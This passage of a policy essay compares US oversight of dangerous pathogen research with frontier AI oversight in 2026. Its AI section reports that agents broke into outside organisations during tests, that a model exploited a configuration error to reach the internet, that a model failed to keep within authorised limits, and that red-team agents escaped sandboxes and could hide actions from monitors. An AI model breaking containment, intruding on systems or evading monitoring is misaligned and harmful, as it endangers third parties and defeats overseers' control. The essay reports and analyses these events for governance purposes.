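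The dates are somewhat uncertain. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the policy's release eight days later, which would move the first two to 26 October and 25 November. The policy's opening section also gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but a later section gives them 120. NIH committed to the shorter period in its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

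NIH's guidance had apparently not appeared by 16 November. In *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to that date, Harvard Medical School still advised institutions to watch for it. Neither that list nor the law firm Jones Day's (2026) account of the policy, published on 17 November, mentions that the national review body had been established. The body may exist anyway, but universities would need to know whom they were dealing with.

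In August, NIH published a related draft policy that would extend its biosafety oversight to more kinds of hazardous research, and on 13 November it issued guidance on buying synthetic genetic material. Guidance on dangerous gain-of-function research is harder to write because it has to settle the disputed definitions, and the White House must approve every agency's plan. If the guidance comes out at the end of November, institutions will have about seven weeks to create panels and train researchers before the January deadline.

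The projects already under suspension have waited longest. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) stated that they would remain paused until the agency's own requirements were in place. The suspension ends only when agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. Officials can then start to process the flagged projects under the new rules. By mid-November 2026, some researchers had been waiting more than 15 months to learn whether their work was banned, needed review or should never have been on the list.

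## What funding rules do not reach

The 2026 policy relies on conditions attached to federal funding. A university that takes a federal grant accepts these conditions and can lose the money if it breaks them. A company funded entirely by investors has not accepted them. In most of the United States, its scientists could probably carry out an experiment that the government considers too dangerous to fund without breaking any law, unless the pathogen was on the select agent list.

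The U.S. Government admits in the policy's first footnote that "additional statutory action is required" to stop such research by all US entities. The May 2025 executive order had required the White House science office to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service. Fourteen months later, the policy left the question to an interagency working group.

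### Privately funded work

The policy applies to some privately funded research at institutions that also take federal money. A university with federal life sciences funding must check all its research against the policy's definitions, whoever pays for it. Each year it must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work done without federal funding. Boston University, which said it had paid for its chimeric virus itself, might now have to report such an experiment. But the ban covers only federal funding, so reporting the experiment would not stop it. Agencies pass these reports to White House officials and may treat them as confidential business information, so the people at risk might never hear of the experiment.

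A laboratory with no federal funding doesn't have to report anything. The U.S. Government "strongly encourages" it to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect its eligibility for federal money later. The warning could influence a start-up that hopes to sell the government a vaccine, but a company with other customers has little reason to comply.

The select agent rules are the main exception, because they bind anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed pathogen. But officials have to know about a dangerous virus before they can list it. CDC added certain SARS chimeras only after someone volunteered information about planned research.

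### Bills in Congress and state bans

Legislators have proposed several ways to close the gap. The US Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), sponsored by Republican Rand Paul and Democrat Gary Peters, would give an independent board control over federal funding for high-risk research. The Senate's *Dangerous Viral Gain of Function Research Moratorium Act* (2025), introduced by Republican Roger Marshall, would withhold grants from whole institutions. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a third bill, which would regulate companies that make synthetic DNA. Florida went further in 2023 and banned the creation of enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.

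| Measure | What it restricts | Who decides | Penalty | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Research Review Act | Federal funding for high-risk research without the board's approval | Nine-member board, by majority vote | Referral for debarment from federal funding | On the Senate calendar, June 2026 |
| Dangerous Viral Gain of Function Research Moratorium Act | Federal research grants to any institution conducting gain-of-function research | Congress, by setting the rule in law | Loss of grants | In committee when Marshall asked for a vote |
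| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Sale of synthetic DNA without screening orders and customers | Secretary of Commerce | Fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations | Introduced January 2026 |
| Florida statute | Research reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | State health department, through the courts | Court order to stop | In force since May 2023 |

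The Risky Research Review Act would correct the main weaknesses of P3CO. The board's decisions would bind the funding agency, whereas the new national review body can only make recommendations. The board would also make the final decision on whether a project was high-risk, so an institute such as NIAID could not keep a project from the board by reading the definition narrowly. Applicants would have to classify their work under penalty of perjury. An official who knowingly failed to check their answers would face discipline and permanently lose any security clearance.

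The president would appoint an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. All of them would have to be US citizens who had not worked for the federal government in the previous three years. The director would also be a scientist, so life scientists would hold at least six of the nine seats. The bill reserves no seat for an ethicist or a layperson.

Agencies would have to notify the board 30 days before every life sciences award, whether or not it looked risky. At the rate NIAID issued grants in 2013, that institute alone would send about four notices each working day to a board with at most 25 staff. The board could probably review most of them only briefly.

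In *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (2026), Robert Redfield, a former director of CDC, and Robert Moffit of the Heritage Foundation supported the bill and argued for taking the final decision away from NIH. A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2, according to *Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (2025), a release from Paul's office. The committee sent it to the full US Senate that September, and PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed it as awaiting action in June 2026. The bill would cover only federally funded research. Its main advantage over the 2026 policy would be that a later president could not revoke it without Congress.

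The US Senate text of Senator Marshall's bill would bar federal research grants to any institution "conducting gain-of-function research", even if someone else funds that work. This goes further than Marshall's description in a speech published by his office, where he told the Senate that the bill "does one simple thing", which was to stop taxpayers from funding the research. A university could therefore lose its federal grants for cancer research or physics because of one privately financed virus experiment. That would be a strong reason not to host the experiment, but if gain of function were defined loosely, the bill could also cut off grants to universities doing ordinary biology. Marshall asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The policy's call for a new statute implies that neither his bill nor Paul's had become law by July 2026.

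The third bill, from the Republican Tom Cotton, would directly require private companies to check who was ordering DNA and whether the sequence was dangerous. Fleetwood quotes the fines from the bill's text in *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*. The bill could make deliberate misuse harder regardless of who funded the work, but it would not give officials a say in whether a legitimate laboratory should do a dangerous experiment.

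Florida's ban does apply to private laboratories. Field (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Governor Ron DeSantis said his state was the first to adopt one. The law, *Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research prohibited* (2023), makes no exception for useful research and sets up no panel to weigh benefits. It exempts research funded or conducted before 11 May 2023.

Enforcement is the weak point of Florida's ban. The state health department can ask a court to stop a violation, but only researchers applying for state or local money have to disclose such work. Officials might hear about a private experiment only from an employee or a published paper. The law also defines a potential pandemic pathogen as both highly transmissible and highly virulent, a double requirement that the NSABB wanted to relax in 2023. The ban applies only within Florida, so it would not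 have stopped either of the ferret experiments, which took place in Wisconsin and Rotterdam.

A Texas bill relied more on fines. According to LegiPlex's *Texas Senate Bill SB1488* (2025), a laboratory that failed to report as required would pay $50,000 to $100,000, and a university that broke the rules would lose its state funding. The fines would hurt a small laboratory, but a large drug company could treat them as a business expense.

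### Rules in other countries

Because NIH had co-funded Fouchier's work, the 2014 pause held up some of his projects in Rotterdam. The rest of his research came under Dutch and European law. The European Union requires anyone who genetically modifies a microorganism to assess the risk and get consent from the national authority before doing more hazardous work. These duties apply whoever funds the work. But they mainly concern containment, so a well-equipped laboratory can meet them without showing that the experiment is worth the danger.

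The Dutch government also used export law. In 2012 it told Fouchier he needed a licence to send his revised ferret paper to *Science*, because the paper contained technology with possible weapons uses. He applied under protest and received the licence that April. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement, arguing that European rules exempt basic research. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside two years later without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

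Unlike an American grant condition, export control bound Fouchier regardless of who funded him. But it applied only when he wanted to send the results abroad, months after he had made the virus.

Europe has kept to national oversight since then. The working group of European science academies that rejected a single calculation of risks and benefits also preferred national arrangements to a new European review body. National oversight lets each country build on laws its laboratories already follow and reach its own answer about the same experiment, as Canada and the Netherlands did in 2012 when they differed over the containment of H5N1.

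China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, is in some ways stricter on paper than American policy. It requires organisations to register or get approval for biotechnology research it classes as medium- or high-risk, and bars individuals from doing such work on their own. The government can fine an organisation 1 million to 10 million yuan for prohibited research, or more if it has profited. Outsiders have trouble judging how well officials enforce the law. NIH, for example, could not obtain laboratory notebooks from Wuhan even for work it had helped pay for.

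International rules are mostly advice. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework for how governments, funders, institutions and publishers should manage the risks of life sciences research. WHO cannot compel a country to adopt the framework or admit inspectors to its laboratories. Smallpox is the exception, because governments have agreed to keep the live virus at only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. A WHO committee reviews proposed research with the virus, and WHO teams inspect both sites. This arrangement shows that international review of dangerous experiments is possible, but smallpox has been eradicated and very few laboratories ever needed the virus. Influenza is everywhere, and hundreds of laboratories have good reasons to keep it.

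The Biological Weapons Convention binds its member countries not to develop or hold biological agents of types or in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". But a virologist who alters a bird flu virus to prepare for a pandemic has a peaceful purpose, however dangerous the result. The convention also has no system for inspecting laboratories. Negotiators worked on one for years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

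### Does a national ban move the work abroad?

If other countries allow what the United States forbids, a ban might just move the experiments there, perhaps to laboratories with weaker precautions. Marshall believes this has already happened. He told the Senate that when the research became harder to do in America, "the funding was simply offshored".

The dates in the best-known case do not support him. NIAID's grant to EcoHealth Alliance, which paid for the Wuhan work, began in June 2014, four months before the pause. The disputed experiments went ahead because NIH decided the pause did not cover them, so a stricter funder could have withheld the money.

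Fouchier's return to work in 2013, before the American guidelines were ready, is better evidence that national rules have limits. But he had been based in Rotterdam all along, so his research had not moved there from another country.

Some foreign research would have happened whatever Washington did. In May 2013, more than a year before the pause, Chinese scientists reported hybrid flu viruses that spread through the air between guinea pigs. The molecular biologist Alina Chan wrote in the *New York Times* that at least 53 laboratories in 22 countries now operate at biosafety level 4, up from at least 13 in 1999. *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research* quotes her figures; it appeared in The Defender, an outlet run by an anti-vaccine group. More countries could therefore take up such work, but the figures are not evidence that American restrictions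 caused the growth.

The closest good study concerns research on human embryonic stem cells, for which President George W. Bush restricted federal funding in 2001. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimate that American publications fell 35 to 40% short of the number expected without the restriction, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. The recovery came from elite American universities and from Americans working with foreign partners. California's voters also approved $3 billion of state money for stem cell research in 2004.

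Stem cell scientists found ways round a funding restriction, including foreign collaboration, but it took a few years. They also had support that research on dangerous viruses lacks. Patients' groups campaigned for stem cell research, and investors hoped to profit from it. Voters approved a $3 billion fund for it, and they seem very unlikely to do the same for work that makes bird flu more transmissible.

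A similar study of virus research could test the claim properly. It would count the experiments covered by the 2014 pause or the 2026 ban, by country and funder, before and after each restriction. It would compare them with virus research that the restriction did not cover, to account for existing growth. If the covered work grew faster abroad than the uncovered work, that would suggest displacement. A laboratory that moved, or a foreign funder that took over a project an American agency had dropped, would be stronger evidence. Nobody could yet do this study for the 2026 ban, because papers often appear years after the experiments begin.

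A ban can lower the world's risk even if some of the stopped work restarts in another country. If an experiment is three times as likely to cause a pandemic there, the ban still lowers the risk as long as less than a third of the work restarts. If the experiment is ten times as dangerous there, the limit is a tenth. Officials currently don't know how much of the work moves or how safely it is done after it moves, and they would need to know both to judge a ban's effect.

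The 2026 policy has a related drawback. It forbids funding any life sciences research in countries of concern, including harmless work, so American agencies lose the chance to attach safety conditions there. Those conditions failed in Wuhan, so the loss may be small, but a foreign laboratory with no American money has even less reason to report an accident to Washington. The U.S. Government says it encourages other countries to stop the dangerous research too, but it hasn't offered them anything in return.

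### Mirror life

In at least one case, scientists in several countries called for a halt before anyone had done the dangerous experiment, which was to create a mirror organism. Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, are built from left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism, which nobody has made yet, would use the opposite forms.

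In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. They warned that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants, whose immune systems would struggle to recognise them. The viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check might not recognise them either, so the bacteria could spread through the environment with little to stop them. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without strong new evidence that they would be safe, and asked funders not to support attempts to create them.

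Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up. Her co-authors included several scientists in China, as well as Relman and Inglesby, two veterans of the gain-of-function dispute.

The warning about mirror organisms led to international meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. In 2026 the US government included the creation of these organisms in its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. This definition again restricts only federal funding, and the scientists' appeal is not binding.

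Restraint was easier here partly because researchers had little to give up. No laboratory had made a mirror bacterium, which the group thought was at least a decade away, and few careers depended on making one. By contrast, Fouchier and Kawaoka had already made their viruses and written their papers by 2011, and a halt would have stopped work that their laboratories were built to do.

The usual defence of gain-of-function research, that nature may produce the same pathogen anyway, also doesn't apply to mirror bacteria. Natural bacteria are not going to turn into them, so there is no natural outbreak to prepare for, and the danger arises only if someone makes them. The main practical benefit researchers hoped for was longer-lasting drugs, since the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly. Chemists can already make many such molecules without a living mirror cell, and the group wanted that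 work to continue.

It is also hard to dismiss a call to stop a project as uninformed or hostile to science when it comes from the people who know most about the project and would gain from it. In the flu dispute, most of the warnings came from outside the laboratories concerned, so the virologists who did the work could answer that their critics didn't understand it.

The agreement will be harder to keep as the technology improves. Some components of a mirror cell would be useful for making drugs but would also bring the whole organism closer, and scientists disagree about which of them to restrict. A laboratory that has spent years on such a component will have staff, grants and perhaps investors to protect, and may be in much the same position as the flu laboratories in 2011. In most countries, a company without public funding could take the next step without asking anyone.

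## Frontier AI oversight compared part by part

American rules on dangerous pathogen research work mostly through federal grants. Only a few companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and they use mostly private money. Because these companies can do without federal grants, governments that want to restrain them have had to pass laws or ask them for promises.

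The table compares the two regimes as of December 2026, when neither is complete. New York's AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and American universities have until about 16 January to set up the review panels that the July 2026 pathogen policy requires.

| Part | Dangerous pathogen research in the United States | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Someone expects an experiment to have a dangerous result, or it has one | A company trains or releases a large enough model, or has a serious incident |
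| Who can order a stop | The funding agency, by withholding federal money | The company itself; the European Commission, for models on the EU market |
| How the rules define covered work | By seven outcomes and their possible harm to society | Mainly by the computing power used in training, and in the state laws also by revenue |
| Who estimates the risk | The researcher and a panel at the same institution | The company |
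| Who reviews the estimate | The funding agency, advised by a national body | The European Commission, if it chooses; auditors in Illinois from 2028; evaluators whom the companies invite |
| What the public learns | The national body's recommendations, once a year | Safety frameworks and reports on new models, but little about incidents |
| What penalty follows | Loss of federal funding, and up to five years' ineligibility | In the EU, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; in New York, up to $1 million, then $3 million |

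AI oversight is stronger in that its laws cover private companies, its largest fines can exceed €1 billion, and developers must publish their safety plans. The pathogen rules are stronger before work starts, because a virologist who wants federal money for a borderline experiment needs a review first. Nobody outside an AI company has to approve a training run, and no American official has clear power to stop one.

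### Computing power or expected results

New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The count includes any later training by the developer. The strictest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A company can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and nobody has to predict what the model will be able to do. The pathogen rules depend on predicting what an experiment's pathogen will be able to do, which is why NIH and its critics could read the same definition and disagree about whether it covered the Wuhan experiments.

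Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A model just below the limit could be almost as capable as one just above it, yet its developer would have no duties under New York's law. The 2014 funding pause had a similar weakness, since it named three kinds of virus and left out Ebola. The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy are harder to apply, but they describe what people fear.

The two regimes also have opposite gaps. The pathogen policy covers universities that take federal money but not most private laboratories. New York's law covers companies but exempts qualifying research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The AI gap probably matters less for now, because few universities could afford to train a model of the size the law covers.

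Legislators have also put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes California's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. New York uses the same figures. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's definition covers a model that gives expert help with a biological or other weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The pathogen policy refers to "significant negative societal consequences" and gives examples but no figures. Officials are more likely to agree on whether a harm meets a numerical threshold, although 50 injuries is far below the millions of deaths at issue in the flu dispute.

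### Pauses that the companies imposed on themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an investigation published in August, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had taken part.

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful actions) on its latest models intended for release. A second reason, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level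 of cyber capability in the company's own safety framework.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

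In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

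| Company and month | What it stopped | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release; its largest planned training run | Both restarted, the largest run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments; external cyber evaluations | The training pause lasted several weeks; it is unclear when the evaluations resumed |
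| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new release date known |

The September pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. Some used previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and restarted training. It reported that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

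These pauses most resemble the flu researchers' moratorium of 2012, because the people doing the work chose what to stop and decided when it was safe to continue. The AI pauses were much shorter than the 2014 funding pause, which lasted more than three years, but not necessarily worse. OpenAI had specific flaws to find and could look for them by attacking its own defences, whereas the funding pause could end as soon as a policy existed, whether or not any laboratory had become safer.

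It is hard for outsiders to know whether the repairs worked. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

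OpenAI also changed its rules for stopping work. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the people who want to continue have to show that continuing is safe. By comparison, the CDC took months to discover its H5N1 contamination in 2014.

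OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company has a reason to keep paying for it while people still remember a serious break-in, but no American law requires that level of monitoring.

### What the law requires of AI companies

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, test them against attacks and report serious incidents, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold.

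The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. It could fine a company with worldwide turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion for refusing.

These powers apply regardless of who funds the work, unlike the pathogen policy. But they mainly cover models on the market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test. The Commission would probably have had no clear power to halt the training that OpenAI paused voluntarily.

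In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first state law aimed specifically at advanced AI. The law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, to protect whistleblowers, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

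New York's version will give companies only 72 hours to file these reports, starting when they conclude, or have good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Every three months, large developers will also have to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). These summaries matter because several of the 2026 incidents involved models that companies were still testing or training.

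New York opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University, announced with $55 million in donations and capital, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If the centre gets enough access, it could give New York the kind of expert reviewer that NIH's critics have long wanted, one separate from the organisation that does or pays for the work.

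An important warning could still go unreported. New York counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack is not known to have hurt anyone. California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, so a similar attack might count there. Under the stricter pathogen policy, a researcher whose experiment may have become dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours, even if nothing has escaped. The state AI laws mainly require companies to publish and report, which they can do while they keep training.

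Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and, unlike the other two states' laws, requires independent audits of large developers from 2028. These companies must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, send them monthly updates on their reports, and send officers and directors a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois audits are compulsory, unlike the national pathogen review body's random audits, but an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own framework without testing whether the framework was good enough.

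The state fines are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum fine for a repeated violation, $3 million, is 0.6% of $500 million, the revenue at which the strictest duties begin, and 0.006% of $50 billion in revenue. Losing federal life sciences funding for five years could hurt a university far more. However, that penalty can't deter a laboratory that has no federal funding, whereas a fine can be enforced against any company the law covers.

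How long the state laws will survive is uncertain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and notes that Michigan and Massachusetts have bills similar to the existing state laws. KPMG (2026) warns that federal officials may challenge or override some state laws under Executive Order 14365. The federal government has direct control over pathogen research through its funding, but in AI it may restrain the states, which have acted first.

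### Promises without legal force

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. State transparency laws can hold companies to the safety commitments they publish, but each company writes its own commitments and can later weaken them.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

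A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and the others continue, a less careful company may build the most capable model. This argument resembles Marshall's claim that restricting virus research at home sends it abroad, and it has the same weakness, because people can use it to justify continuing whether or not a pause would shift the work. It also makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which may be when companies are taking the most risks.

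Anthropic still paused some of its training in August, so a company can stop without having promised to. The promise mattered because outsiders could have cited it if Anthropic had refused to pause. California might even have been able to enforce the promise if it had been part of the framework that the state requires the company to follow.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could be useful if it has full access and publishes what it finds.

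Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The pilot review by METR and Redwood suggests such evaluators can find problems a company has missed. But the evaluators have no legal right to enter a company and cannot order it to stop.

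Federal policy was still changing in late November. A White House task force on AI had made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks, according to a summary listed by Newsroom America on 23 November. These recommendations are separate from the accord and would need further government action to become binding.

### What outsiders can check

Both regimes rely on the people doing the work for the first estimate of its risk. A virologist attests to whether an experiment is dangerous, and OpenAI itself decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level. They know the work better than any official does, but they also have a lot to lose if it is stopped.

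AI companies have better evidence about containment. OpenAI could set agents to attack its defences, record what they did and repeat the test after each repair. Gryphon had very little data of this kind for biological laboratories. But in the September tests, agents did get out of containment.

The public will learn more about AI companies' plans than it has about the review of dangerous virus experiments. The RAISE Act requires a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed model, and large developers must include the results of their risk assessments. HHS never published the names of its P3CO reviewers, and the public still knows almost nothing about the proposal that NIAID rejected in 2024.

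Companies' incident reports to New York will be exempt from the state's public records law, Bot Mutiny noted. There is good reason to keep some details secret, because a report might describe an unfixed security flaw, but the state could still publish the number and type of incidents without helping attackers. So far the companies have chosen how much to reveal. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, but the organisations' names and the details of most cases are not public.

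Pathogen researchers and the public have had more chance to influence the rules in advance. NIH held six regional listening sessions before drafting its new biosafety policy, then accepted comments until 19 October, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). OpenAI invited no comparable public comment before it restarted training. A two-month consultation would make little sense for an 11-day security repair, but it would make more sense for the general conditions under which a company may restart. People in other countries share the risk but have no formal say in American decisions in either field.

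### Where the two regimes meet

AI can help scientists predict how a change to a pathogen would affect its spread, severity or drug resistance. The July 2026 pathogen policy covers such work only when it leads to a physical experiment. The U.S. Government does not prohibit funding for purely computational research, even if researchers use software to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern." That term covers research done in a country of concern or by certain foreign institutions and people.

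Suppose a university team with a federal grant uses an AI model to design a bird flu virus that might spread more easily among mammals. The policy allows the team to make the design. If the team then asks for money to build the virus, the policy would probably forbid it. The design work would also lose its funding if the team did it in a country of concern, although the design would be no more dangerous.

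Officials have reasonable grounds for the exemption. A computer file cannot infect anyone, and the 2014 pause exempted modelling for the same reason. Critics of the ferret experiments had also recommended computer models as a safer way to study how viruses adapt, so banning them could have removed one of the best alternatives to the research the policy is meant to stop.

But a design is much easier to copy and share than a virus, and it may help someone who has a laboratory. The U.S. Government recognises this kind of harm by including dangerous information in its definition of serious consequences for society. Under the exemption, however, work on a dangerous design can still receive funding as long as nobody proposes to build it.

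Under the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences, its science office is to convene officials from several agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Monitoring is the group's only assigned task, although Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes it as an oversight body. The policy states no power for the group to stop a project and sets no deadline for its first meeting or report.

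A dangerous biology model could fall outside both New York's AI law and the pathogen policy. Developers can train specialised biology models with far less computing power than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the law may not apply to them. The pathogen policy does not apply if the model only produces designs.

Chan and colleagues found no standard thresholds for deciding when a model's biological abilities are too dangerous, and no binding system for checking access to such models. They want developers to test models before release and limit access in proportion to the risk. The release decision is especially important because a developer that lets anyone download a model may lose the ability to enforce later safeguards. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey proposed in *Nature* that policies on dual-use research take account of AI, according to a digest by Homeland Security News Wire.

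Governments and companies are also trying to control the step between a design and a living organism. In June 2026, Altman, Amodei and other technology leaders and scientists signed an open letter asking legislators to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. They warned that AI could weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons.

On 5 November the US government published a screening policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* report. For the first time, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic genetic material, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply by about 11 October 2027.

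Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he doubted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must carry out much of the policy, would get enough money to do so quickly. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the rules apply only to new machines, leaving those already in laboratories open to misuse. She also noted that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA.

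Britain is also funding defence through a planned AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in computing power and access to their models, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. It will initially work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Defenders of the ferret experiments promised similar benefits, but these aims do not in themselves require making a virus more dangerous. The lab will need safeguards for its independence because it will depend partly on companies whose products may add to the threat.

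The main gap in the American DNA screening policy, as in the pathogen policy, is that it covers only people who receive federal money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the policy will push suppliers to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to get DNA for malicious use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend the requirement to everyone. Until it does, a privately funded laboratory can buy from a supplier that does not screen its orders.

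## How far the precedent applies to AI

People who want governments to restrain frontier AI sometimes point to the history of gain-of-function research. Their argument from precedent goes roughly like this:

1. The US government halted some virus research because experts thought it might kill millions. It acted before anyone had proved harm, and it left the rest of virology alone.
2. Some AI developers say their own work carries a comparable or greater risk.
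3. Governments should treat comparable risks in comparable ways.
4. So a government may halt some AI development before anyone has proved harm.

### Checking the steps

The history in the first step is roughly right, although "halted" is too strong for a funding pause with exemptions, and experts disagreed enormously about the danger. A government's order also did not by itself make the pause right, so a critic such as Arturo Casadevall could accept the whole history and still reject the conclusion. The reasoning behind the pause might carry over to AI: serious but disputed estimates of an enormous harm can justify a limited, temporary stop while officials find out more.

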